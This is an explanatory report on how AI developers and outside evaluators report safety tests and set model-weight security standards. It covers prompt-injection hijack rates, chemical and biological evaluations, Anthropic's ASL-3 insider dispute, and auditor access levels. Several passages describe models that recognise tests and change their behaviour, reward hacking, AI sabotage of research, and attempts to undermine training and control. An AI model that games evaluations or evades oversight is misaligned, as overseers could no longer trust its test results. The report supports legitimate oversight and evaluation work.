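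Attackers had no successes against Opus 5 in 129 browser environments with safeguards on, but they succeeded in 11 of those environments with safeguards off. With auto mode on, the much weaker Opus 4.8 failed only once in 1,290 attempts, and Mythos 5, which attackers had hijacked in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards, did not fail at all. Most of the protection came from the safeguards, so The Decoder's headline overstated the model's role.

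Anthropic had called that browser test adaptive. For a similar test of 110 environments in the Fable 5.1 card, it said that testers had developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused them on newer models. If they developed the browser test's attacks the same way, the zero shows that auto mode stops attacks designed for an older model. An attacker who studied auto mode itself might do better.

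### What a report on biological and chemical tests should contain

An attack success rate has an obvious meaning. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon are harder to interpret, because they often consist of exam questions. A reader who learns that a model answered 60% of the questions correctly still doesn't know whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

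McCaslin and colleagues wrote the reporting standard STREAM to deal with this problem, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

| Subject | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The threat model, the results that would show or rule out a dangerous ability, and an example question with an answer |
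| Scoring | The number and type of questions, how experts wrote and checked the marking criteria, and who or what did the marking |
| Conditions | The exact version of the model, the safeguards in force, and the prompts and tools used to get its best performance |
| Results | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How human experts did, or a reason for using some other comparison |
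| Interpretation | The conclusion, the evidence that would overturn it, expected near-term progress, the time allowed for review before release, and any notable disagreements |

The STREAM standard measures only how well a developer reports its test, so a poor test can still get a high score.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped write it. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, and the group then settled any differences. They sent their assessments to the companies and considered the replies before finishing.

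Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and the other seven by none. No single report came close to combining the best practices of all three companies. For its best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google 5 of 19. All three used versions of the same virology test. Google gave its margin of error but left out the scores of human experts, while the other two companies did the reverse.

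The companies published these reports before STREAM existed, so they had not broken a promise to follow it. Reed and colleagues also chose unusually detailed reports, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse. They did not score laboratory-style studies with human participants or attempts by experts to misuse the model, because STREAM doesn't yet cover them.

A missing detail about a test can hide a model's progress. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test, the same as the older o1, which suggests no increase in risk. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer to each question. SecureBio recommends a harder version in which the model has to pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version may have been unable to distinguish between them.

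None of the reports gave an example question, fully described how testers drew out the model's best performance, or specified which results would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. Developers have reasons to keep test questions private, but a single example, with any dangerous details removed, would give away very little. An example would have been especially useful for Anthropic's private test of bioweapons knowledge, because readers could not tell whether its 33 questions asked for simple facts or detailed planning. With so few questions, a score near 50% would also have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

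### From results to conclusions

Critics of the 2025 reports made the more basic complaint that the results mostly did not support the companies' conclusions. The companies published scores that often looked high, then judged that the model was not too dangerous without explaining how the scores supported that judgment.

Google DeepMind, for example, published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests and compared them only with those of older Gemini models. The company concluded that the model lacked dangerous ability because it could not yet consistently or completely help a person through the key stages of making a weapon. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three tests and come within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison favors Gemini on the virology test because the experts took the harder version.

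If a model can match experts on every published test and still be safe, then either the tests don't measure the dangerous ability or the conclusion that it is safe depended on other evidence. Google mentioned more open-ended testing but gave no results from it. It also did not state what score would have changed its conclusion.

Google could reasonably answer that choosing the right answer to a question about laboratory work is much easier than guiding a beginner through the work. If so, a high score shows neither that a model is dangerous nor that it is safe. A low score would have been reassuring, because a model that can't answer the questions probably can't do the harder task. Once models match the experts on these tests, the developer needs different evidence that they are safe.

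The critics also doubted that companies were getting the best performance from their models. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for a Claude model on one set of AI research tasks, while METR had earlier given the same model 0.51. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but did not explain why. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a similar test, then about 0.72 after allowing for several attempts.

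### With and without safeguards

A weak score may also mean that the model refused to answer. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, 2025) therefore argue that companies should test dangerous abilities both before and after adding safeguards. The first test shows what an attacker would gain by stealing the model or finding a jailbreak, and the second shows how well the safeguards work. At the time of their survey, OpenAI had reported both results for o1, while Anthropic had reported only results from before safeguards for Claude, and Google only results from after safeguards for Gemini 1.5.

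The researchers, who work at the safety organisation FAR.AI, illustrated the point with four models. They could not get versions without safeguards, so they measured ability with chemistry questions too harmless to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests from someone who wanted to build a chemical weapon.

| Model | Correct answers to harmless questions | Dangerous requests it complied with |
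|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

A report on ability alone would have made o1 and GPT-4o look equally dangerous. A report on refusals alone would have grouped o1 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, although a thief who removed the safeguards would get much more help with chemistry from o1. Bowen and colleagues present this comparison as a demonstration, not a formal safety assessment. The models are now old, and exam questions only roughly measure the ability to help build a weapon.

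OpenAI's Astra card still does not separate the model's resistance to attack from the effect of its safeguards. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model without its production safeguards. It states that those safeguards make successful attacks much more difficult, but does not report by how much. For the Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark, it reported Astra's result only with safeguards enabled, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement from 27.0% to 8.5% came from a better model and how much from better safeguards.

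Anthropic now gives both results for most of its prompt injection tests. In a test of online influence campaigns, it also used a version of its model that had less training in refusing harmful requests, and noted that the finished model declined the same tasks.

### Gaps that later reports have closed

For the influence test, Anthropic also published some of the reasoning that critics had found missing in 2025. It defined the danger level in advance as running a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight and winning the trust of real people. The less restricted version of Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios, within the range for that level. Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive because the scores were close to the test's maximum and the targets were simulated by another Claude model.

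Readers can disagree with that judgment only because Anthropic published more than the scores. A sceptic might argue that a test on which scores are already near the maximum gives no reason for confidence, and that a cautious company would treat the model as dangerous until a better test showed otherwise. Anthropic says it is strengthening its safeguards while it develops such a test.

Developers have also begun to publish their corrections. OpenAI's Astra card opens with a dated list of changes, including revised health scores after the company found a mistake in its test settings. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan had labelled some earlier runs as being without extended reasoning when the models had used it. The attack success rate for Opus 5 operating a computer without extended reasoning rose from 0.39% to 3.57% in the corrected test, which also included fallback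 to older models.

Companies still differ in how much they publish about their own tests, though less than they used to. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "a light read" and wrote that it lacked many things found in Anthropic's cards. OpenAI added its prompt injection results later.

Anthropic has tried an unusual check for omissions. It gave Claude Mythos 5 access to many of the company's internal discussions and asked it to compare them with a draft of the Fable 5.1 card's alignment section, which covers unwanted behaviour by Fable 5.1 itself. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate but listed several omissions, including two observations by outside partners. Anthropic published the review and replied that it needed the partners' approval to describe those observations. Readers can learn from the review about gaps they could not have found themselves,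 but the reviewer was another Anthropic product, working from material that Anthropic had selected.

More detail can also leave an important question unanswered. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions in November. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a writer using the name cheema examined how the new system card deals with models that recognise tests. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema found little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour had changed as a result. The audit may therefore have made the model look safer than it is, by an unknown amount.

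## Security standards that developers write for themselves

Developers can measure resistance to prompt injection, but they publish almost no test results on how well they protect model weights from theft. Instead they publish standards, which describe the attackers a company intends to keep out and the protections it will use. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard is a well-documented example. Anthropic wrote the standard, announced in May 2025 that it was in effect, disagreed with critics about what it meant, and rewrote the policy containing it nine months after the announcement.

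Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. In 2025 it required "AI Safety Level 3" protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These protections included a deployment standard to address misuse of the product and a security standard to address theft of the model's weights. Anthropic applied both standards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

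### The attackers it covered

Anthropic's security standard required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reprints the full text, including a list of the attackers the standard was meant to protect against.

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Activist hackers, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime and terrorist groups | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws |
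| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | State programmes that target Anthropic in particular |
| Insiders with no access to systems that process model weights | Insiders who have that access or can request it, and insiders working for a state |
| Corporate espionage teams | |

Anthropic left the strongest attackers out of its standard because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. A state that already has a weapons programme gains little from a chatbot's advice on biology. But a state might steal a model for commercial or military reasons, and the stolen copy could then spread to people who would gain a lot from it. Anthropic could therefore meet its standard even if a determined intelligence service could still steal the weights.

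### What Anthropic reported in May 2025

The activation report describes six ways attackers could reach the model weights, including stolen laptops, compromised software suppliers and office break-ins. Anthropic said it had added more than 100 controls, and it explained four of them in some detail.

Anthropic's most unusual security measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Weights are very large files, so a slow connection gives defenders time to notice a theft. Copying one terabyte of weights would take a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days at ten megabits per second. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and did not publish them. It expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low.

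Another control requires a second person to approve any access to the weights. The employee requesting access must also use a physical security key and give a reason, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also blocked unapproved programs on employees' computers and tightened its review of changes to sensitive code, using Claude to help check routine changes.

Under the standard, about 5–10% of employees were expected to work on security or closely related jobs. Anthropic reported 5.2%, after reporting around 8% a year earlier. The company was growing quickly, so the number of security staff may have risen even as the percentage fell, and the two figures may not cover the same jobs.

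Anthropic did not report how well any of these security controls had performed in a test. It mentioned simulated attacks by its own testers, but not whether the testers reached the weights. It also said it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls but did not say how many there were, which matters because a thief needs only one server exempt from the bandwidth limit.

The standard's section on audits asked for plans, and listed what Anthropic expected the plans to include:

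- independent validation of the threat model and risk assessment
- an audit that samples the controls to see whether they work in practice
- regular, broad tests by outside experts in breaking into systems

The requirement was to develop plans, so Anthropic could meet it before the audits were complete. The activation report says that third parties had audited the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and made important suggestions. It does not name the auditors, describe their findings or give their overall opinion. A design audit also cannot show whether employees follow the procedures.

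Anthropic also listed several outside certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. For these, independent auditors assess a company's general security management and controls, but they do not determine whether a criminal gang could steal model weights. Anthropic had good reason to keep detailed audit findings from attackers, but it could have published the auditors' names and the audits' dates, scope and conclusions without revealing much.

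### The change eight days before launch

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote in the standard. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded every insider who had access, or could request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision.

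Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The weapons threat that ASL-3 addressed involved many people getting access to a model without safeguards, which the company thought was more likely to happen through a widely shared jailbreak than through theft. Relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights, so excluding them did not change the risk much. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic was mainly worried that the AI would sabotage the company's work from inside, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

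Critics doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic had not said how many employees could request access, and at an AI company they might be a large share of the technical staff. Critics also argued that a company vulnerable to theft by its own employees is probably vulnerable to criminals, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic's two-person rule partly addresses this, since a criminal who controls one account still needs a second person's approval. The rule's effectiveness depends on how many exceptions it had, which Anthropic did not publish.

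Critics also asked why Anthropic changed the standard just before it had to apply, if the company could have met the old one. They acknowledged that there could be innocent explanations, such as temporary protections that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep. A more sympathetic commentator argued that a company learns more about a risk as the risk gets closer, and may honestly conclude that its original standard was too strict. But outsiders cannot tell whether such a correction is honest or merely convenient. A notice period before any weakening takes effect would at least let them object in time, but Anthropic's policy did not require one.

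Anthropic had handled earlier lapses in a similar way. When it reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024, it disclosed that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and that one round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic itself found the missed deadline, judged that it posed minimal risk, and extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush, though few companies volunteer such failures and a longer interval may well produce better tests.

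### Partner data centres

The new wording mattered again in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude in its data centres, as Amazon and Google already did. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) argued that this arrangement broke the standard.

The argument starts from the list of covered attackers, which includes corporate espionage teams. Claude is available in many Amazon and Google cloud regions, so copies of its weights are probably in many ordinary data centres. If a senior executive at either company ordered a theft, the thieves could get physical access to the machines, which would make the machines' memory very hard to protect. Anthropic had published a paper on how to make such theft harder, and Habryka believed that most of the paper's recommendations were not yet standard practice.

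Habryka thought such a theft unlikely. He put the chance that any of the three cloud companies would consider an attempt worthwhile in the following year at about 6%. He complained that Anthropic had promised one thing and was doing another, which made the policy a poor guide to its behaviour, but he did not call its choice especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but he could not discuss particular partners. Habryka reports that Clinton later said the May amendment on insiders dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also said the attack was outside the policy's scope. He doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners or that their executives would approve such a plan.

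Both replies counted some people at the cloud companies as Anthropic's "insiders". Habryka found this an extreme stretch of the word. He had understood the exclusion to cover perhaps 50 to 100 people, and thought the broader reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky pointed to the US cybersecurity agency's definition of an insider, which he thought supported his reading, and doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

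That answer exposed another ambiguity, because the footnote referred to access to "systems that process model weights", which a data-centre manager might have without permission to handle the weights. Karnofsky said he had taken it to mean authorised access to the weights, and even after asking around he was not sure why the policy used different words. On his reading, a manager who could reach the machines but had no such permission was a covered attacker after all, so Anthropic had to protect against that person. His impression was that Anthropic was protecting against such people, but he said that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners.

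Nobody outside Anthropic could determine whether the data centres met the standard. Habryka had inferred their security from a list of cloud regions and general knowledge of how data centres operate. The activation report says that partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insider threats, but gives no evidence that they do. An auditor could have inspected the data centres, but would first have needed to know which people the standard referred to.

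### What became of the standard

Karnofsky told Habryka that he would push for a clearer policy and had come to doubt the value of so much specific detail. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy with far less detail. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on a page updated on 2 December.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the term ASL-3 for protections that are already in place. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" them for models that could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic describes the security part only as "a number of noteworthy security controls" and says the specifics may change. The policy no longer lists the attackers those controls should stop, defines an insider, sets a share of staff for security or calls for an audit of the controls. A third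 party will check each year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the security works.

For more capable models, Anthropic has stopped writing lists of required controls, which it found "overly rigid". It now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Those recommendations include protection at about SL4, the fourth of five security levels defined in a 2024 report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research institute. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL3 organised criminals and many insiders, SL4 the ordinary operations of the most capable state hackers, and SL5 their highest-priority operations. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet the industry recommendations alone, because less careful competitors would then set the pace.

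The rewrite did not remove every firm commitment. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic must keep at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds whatever its competitors do. But Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides whether the argument is good.

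Anthropic has moved its plans for stronger security to a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it does not treat as hard commitments. In the October 2026 version, Anthropic says it hopes and expects to remain highly protected against most attackers, but cannot assure any particular level of protection against future ones. Its main security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027. Anthropic also says in the roadmap that its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The policy recommends SL4 for the industry once systems reach that capability.

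Readers can at least follow the roadmap's changes. In May Anthropic postponed a project on highly isolated networks from mid-May to the end of September, and said it doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved" the project's substance. It had built prototypes and measured how much they slowed down work, but had not concentrated on matching physical security.

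Anthropic also relied on its own judgment of its security in November, when it delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to improve safety and security. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei may extend the delay if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January. A delay costs a company money, so it is better evidence of concern than a sentence in a policy, but outsiders do not know how much progress Anthropic would consider sufficient.

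### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their levels

The other leading developers define weight security differently, which makes their promises hard to compare. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries below describe their frameworks as they stood in 2025.

| Developer | How it defines the level | Attackers it names | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | A result to achieve, with criteria for showing it | A list of those covered and excluded | Commitment |
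| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Present ASL-3 protections or better | None for the present protections | Commitment for ASL-3; SL4 is a recommendation to the industry |
| OpenAI | A "High" standard made up of security practices, with a "Critical" standard to follow | None | Commitment, which OpenAI may adjust if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | RAND levels from about SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities | Those in RAND's scale | Recommendation |

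Google DeepMind uses a scale that someone else wrote, so it cannot redefine SL3 when that level becomes inconvenient. But it only recommended the levels, and said that whether it adopted them might depend on what other companies did. In its High standard, OpenAI promised to publish summaries of the findings from internal and independent audits. But the standard did not list attackers, so a reader could not tell whether OpenAI meant to stop a lone criminal or a foreign government.

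None of the three had a detailed public plan for keeping out states determined to steal a model. Anthropic's 2025 policy said that the level after ASL-3 would protect against theft by states, but left the details for later. Critics thought this deserved little credit. They estimated that preparing for SL5 would take at least a couple of years, so a company that waits until it needs such protection will get it too late. At the time, Amodei was predicting AI smarter than Nobel laureates in most scientific fields by 2027.

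Companies have an understandable reason to hold back on very strong security, which slows research because staff have to work through isolated machines and wait for approvals. A company that accepts these delays alone may fall behind its competitors. The critics largely agreed, and asked developers to say publicly what level of security they would choose if they faced no competition. Anthropic now does roughly that in its separate column of industry recommendations, but it has declined to promise the level of protection it considers necessary.

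### What a grader can learn from public documents

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, graded twelve developers' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%. A company's claim to lead the industry can therefore be true even if its framework leaves out most of what the graders were looking for.

However, the score measures a company's framework rather than its security. A developer with a thorough policy that its staff ignored would score better than one with excellent security and a two-page policy. A weighted total can also hide a low score on the part a reader cares about. If the security of model weights made up a tenth of the score, a company could get zero for it and still reach 90%. Scores also go out of date quickly when companies keep rewriting their frameworks. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into force between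 February and July 2026.

Public documents can also omit a serious gap in protection. In 2025 Anthropic reported that filters guarded Opus 4 against requests for help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), those filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. This gap concerned misuse rather than theft, but graders who rely on public documents could miss a gap in theft protection in the same way. The public learned of it in August 2026 from Anthropic's Risk Report, one of the regular reports the new policy requires. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. He says his favourable view depends on presuming that Anthropic has not left out the worst.

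Graders can check some promises for themselves, especially promises to publish. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accuses Anthropic of breaking one of these, and outsiders can check the accusation by comparing the policy with what the company released. They have no comparable way to check a promise about locked rooms and access logs.

Even an auditor with access to the company cannot check a vague promise. If a developer says it has "strong protections against theft", an auditor could spend a month in the building and find nothing that contradicts this, because almost any set of controls fits the description. If the developer instead says that nobody can open the weights without a second person's approval, the auditor can sample 200 accesses from the logs and look for the approvals. If it says that an attacker controlling one employee's laptop could not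 copy the weights within 24 hours, testers can try to copy them from such a laptop in that time.

Anthropic's roadmap included a goal that could be checked. The company aimed to build an automated system that found more substantial ways past its biological-weapons filters than outside contestants did. It compared the two on eight questions and three generations of filter, and the automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 cases. Anthropic still chose the comparison and judged the outcome, but an outsider with the records could repeat that judgement, which they could not do for a standard as vague as "noteworthy security controls".

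A company bound to a detailed list of security measures might spend its effort on ones that no longer matter. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, named many specific measures, such as limits on how much each set of credentials could use a model. The October 2024 version replaced the list with a required result and named the attackers, and some critics who disliked losing the detail came to accept the change. An auditor can work with a fixed result even when the methods are flexible. Version 3.4 also keeps the methods flexible, but it no longer defines the required result for weight security in comparable detail.

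### Why developers still write the standards

Developers often understand the problem earlier and better than anyone else. Anthropic described a bandwidth limit based on the size of model weights as an experimental idea, and a general security standard would be unlikely to include one. Anthropic's staff could try it, learn how data left their systems and adjust the limit without waiting for a committee. The company also put ASL-3 into effect before it had decided that Opus 4 needed it, without a regulator asking for it.

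Publishing a standard can also help a company's own staff carry it out. Anthropic says its policy helped staff in different departments work together on the ASL-3 protections because everyone knew what the company had promised. The public argument over insiders was possible only because Anthropic had published its definition, its changes and its reasons. OpenAI's High standard named no attackers, so critics could not object that it left out a particular type.

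Developers also had no agreed standard to adopt instead. RAND's levels describe which attackers a system should withstand, but someone still has to decide whether a given company has reached SL3. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that no established organisations or procedures exist for the outside review of risk reports it wants. It also concludes that outside bodies should eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

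These are good reasons for developers to write the first standards, but weaker reasons for them to keep deciding whether they comply. Anthropic could act quickly to improve its controls, but it could also narrow the standard eight days before a launch. A company's technical knowledge also does not make it impartial about its own product.

### Compliance that someone else decides

RAND has also considered how to make companies comply with security standards, and distinguishes approaches based on government enforcement, procurement and industry certification. Comparing these with a self-defined standard shows that they differ most in who can refuse a developer.

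| Model | Who would set the requirement | What a developer risks by failing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defined standard | The developer | Public criticism |
| Industry certification | A body that companies set up or recognise | Its certificate, and customers who insist on one |
| Procurement | A government, as a customer | Government contracts |
| Government enforcement | Lawmakers or a regulator | Fines or an order to stop |

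Industry certification would change the dispute over data centres, because a common rulebook would define "insider" for every developer and Anthropic could not amend the footnote alone. Certification could start fairly soon, since auditors already do similar work for SOC 2. But the largest developers would probably have the most influence over the rulebook, and they also rent computing power from the cloud companies whose staff the definition concerns. If developers choose and pay their auditors, each auditor also has a reason not to be the strictest one available.

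A government that buys AI could write its own definition of adequate security into the contract and inspect the data centres before signing. It would not need a new law, and it could use secret intelligence about how foreign states attack. The US Defense Department already sets security rules for its suppliers. For years it relied heavily on suppliers' own statements that they complied, then began to require outside assessments for many of them.

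If a government contract protects only the copy of a model's weights that the government uses, a thief can take an identical copy from an ordinary commercial data centre, a problem that most purchases do not raise. The contract would have to cover every copy, including those that serve the public, and a developer might prefer to give up the sale. Procurement also gives the government no leverage over a company that does not want its business.

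A regulator could impose the same requirement on every developer in the country and punish those that ignored it. It would need inspectors who understand both AI and the methods of state hackers, and such people are scarce and expensive. It might also be slow to correct a bad rule. A law that mandated Anthropic's 2023 list of measures could have forced companies to keep limits after their own engineers had found better alternatives. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by specifying which attackers a developer must defend against and letting the developer choose the methods, which is close to what Anthropic did in October 2024.

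Government enforcement also comes closest to addressing Anthropic's reason for not promising SL4, because every domestic competitor would bear the same cost. Foreign competitors would not unless their own governments adopted similar rules, so Anthropic asks in its policy that countries harmonise their rules.

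## Outside evaluators and their right to publish

Most third-party evaluators need a developer's permission to inspect its security, whereas a regulator could do so without it. Their agreements let the developer decide whom to admit, what to show them and which parts of their draft it can ask them to cut.

Developers value outside assessment for limited purposes. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of AI developers, wrote that outsiders can confirm a safety claim, use methods independent of the developer's, and supply expertise the developer lacks. It thinks they can help both to measure a model's capabilities and to test its safeguards. But the forum recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate", which leaves developers a lot of discretion.

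OpenAI has been more specific. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that in September the company named four areas for outsiders to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish. Two months later, chief executive Sam Altman called outside opinions on safety work "increasingly important and valuable", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

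### From selection to publication

Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, published the terms of its work at OpenAI before starting it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project planned for early December 2026 and covers each step of an evaluation.

OpenAI and Transluce have agreed that Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to vet people who will see its secrets, but it could also use that power to turn away a well-informed critic.

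Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks.

The evaluators will get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited written reasoning. They can also see selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe enough, and they can run some of their own tests. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

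OpenAI receives the draft before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce otherwise has editorial control and may tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise concerns with the committee directly.

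The committee will receive the full findings, while the public version will cover only released models. Suppose Transluce found that a released model deceived its users in 2% of tests and an unreleased successor did so in 20%. The public would read about the 2%, and only OpenAI and the committee would learn that the problem was getting worse.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names three other participants: METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods used to train and control them. Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

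### What access allows an evaluator to conclude

"Access" covers very different arrangements. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. The developer can make this more useful by switching off the model's filters or providing a "helpful-only" version, which is not trained to refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access adds a limited view inside the model, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and may let the evaluator train the model further on the evaluator's own data. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine and change the model's internal calculations and test its filters separately.

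Seeing the probabilities helps most with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer in one reply out of 10,000. An evaluator with black-box access who collected 10,000 replies would have a 37% chance of never seeing it. With grey-box access, the evaluator can calculate how likely the answer is. If it consists of three words, to which the model gives probabilities of 10%, 5% and 2% in turn, the chance of the whole answer is

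0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

The evaluator has to think of the answer first, and the calculation covers only that exact wording. Further training can reveal abilities that a model's refusals normally hide. White-box methods have found harmful behaviour in open models that tests of inputs and outputs missed. But in January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried these methods on a closed model.

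They combine model access, information and time into three access levels.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Basic facts about training and settings, details of the safeguards, and the developer's statements about its own tests | At least 20 working days | Whether the model has obvious weaknesses |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Also a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 working days | A more reliable estimate of the model's abilities, and whether safeguards withstand targeted attacks |
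| AL3 | White-box | Also full internal reports, test transcripts and details of the training data | More than 20 working days | The most accurate estimate available, and whether the developer's reported results are right |

A European code of practice treats 20 days as enough for most tests. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a week or less in 2025. With so little time, evaluators can run existing tests but usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed. They also have little time to use any extra information they receive.

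Even at AL1, an evaluator may have to take the developer's word on important points. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could report that assurance but could not check it without the results.

Deeper access also carries risks for the developer. An evaluator can use a model's word probabilities to infer design details such as its size, and could misuse a helpful-only version. People who test models at several companies might unintentionally carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with ordinary precautions such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, and that AL2 is "clearly within reach". Their assessment of current practice relies on public information, so some evaluators may already have better access than it suggests.

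An evaluator could have excellent access to one model and still know little about the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how far readers can rely on an audit as a whole.

| Level | Kind of audit | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems that relies partly on the company's statements | The claims about those systems appear correct, if the company was honest |
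| AAL-2 | A broader audit of the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | The company's main safety and security claims are well supported, though a determined deception could still succeed |
| AAL-3 | An audit with enough independent checking to expose serious deception | The company is unlikely to have misled the auditor about anything important |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checking by methods built to withstand deception | The claims are reliable enough to support a treaty between governments |

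Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the two higher levels infeasible for now, so nobody can yet offer an audit that would catch a developer determined to cheat. Customers can apply the same reasoning to less advanced products. RockCyber, a security firm, suggests asking whether the assessor examined non-public information or only read the public marketing page.

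### METR's visit to OpenAI

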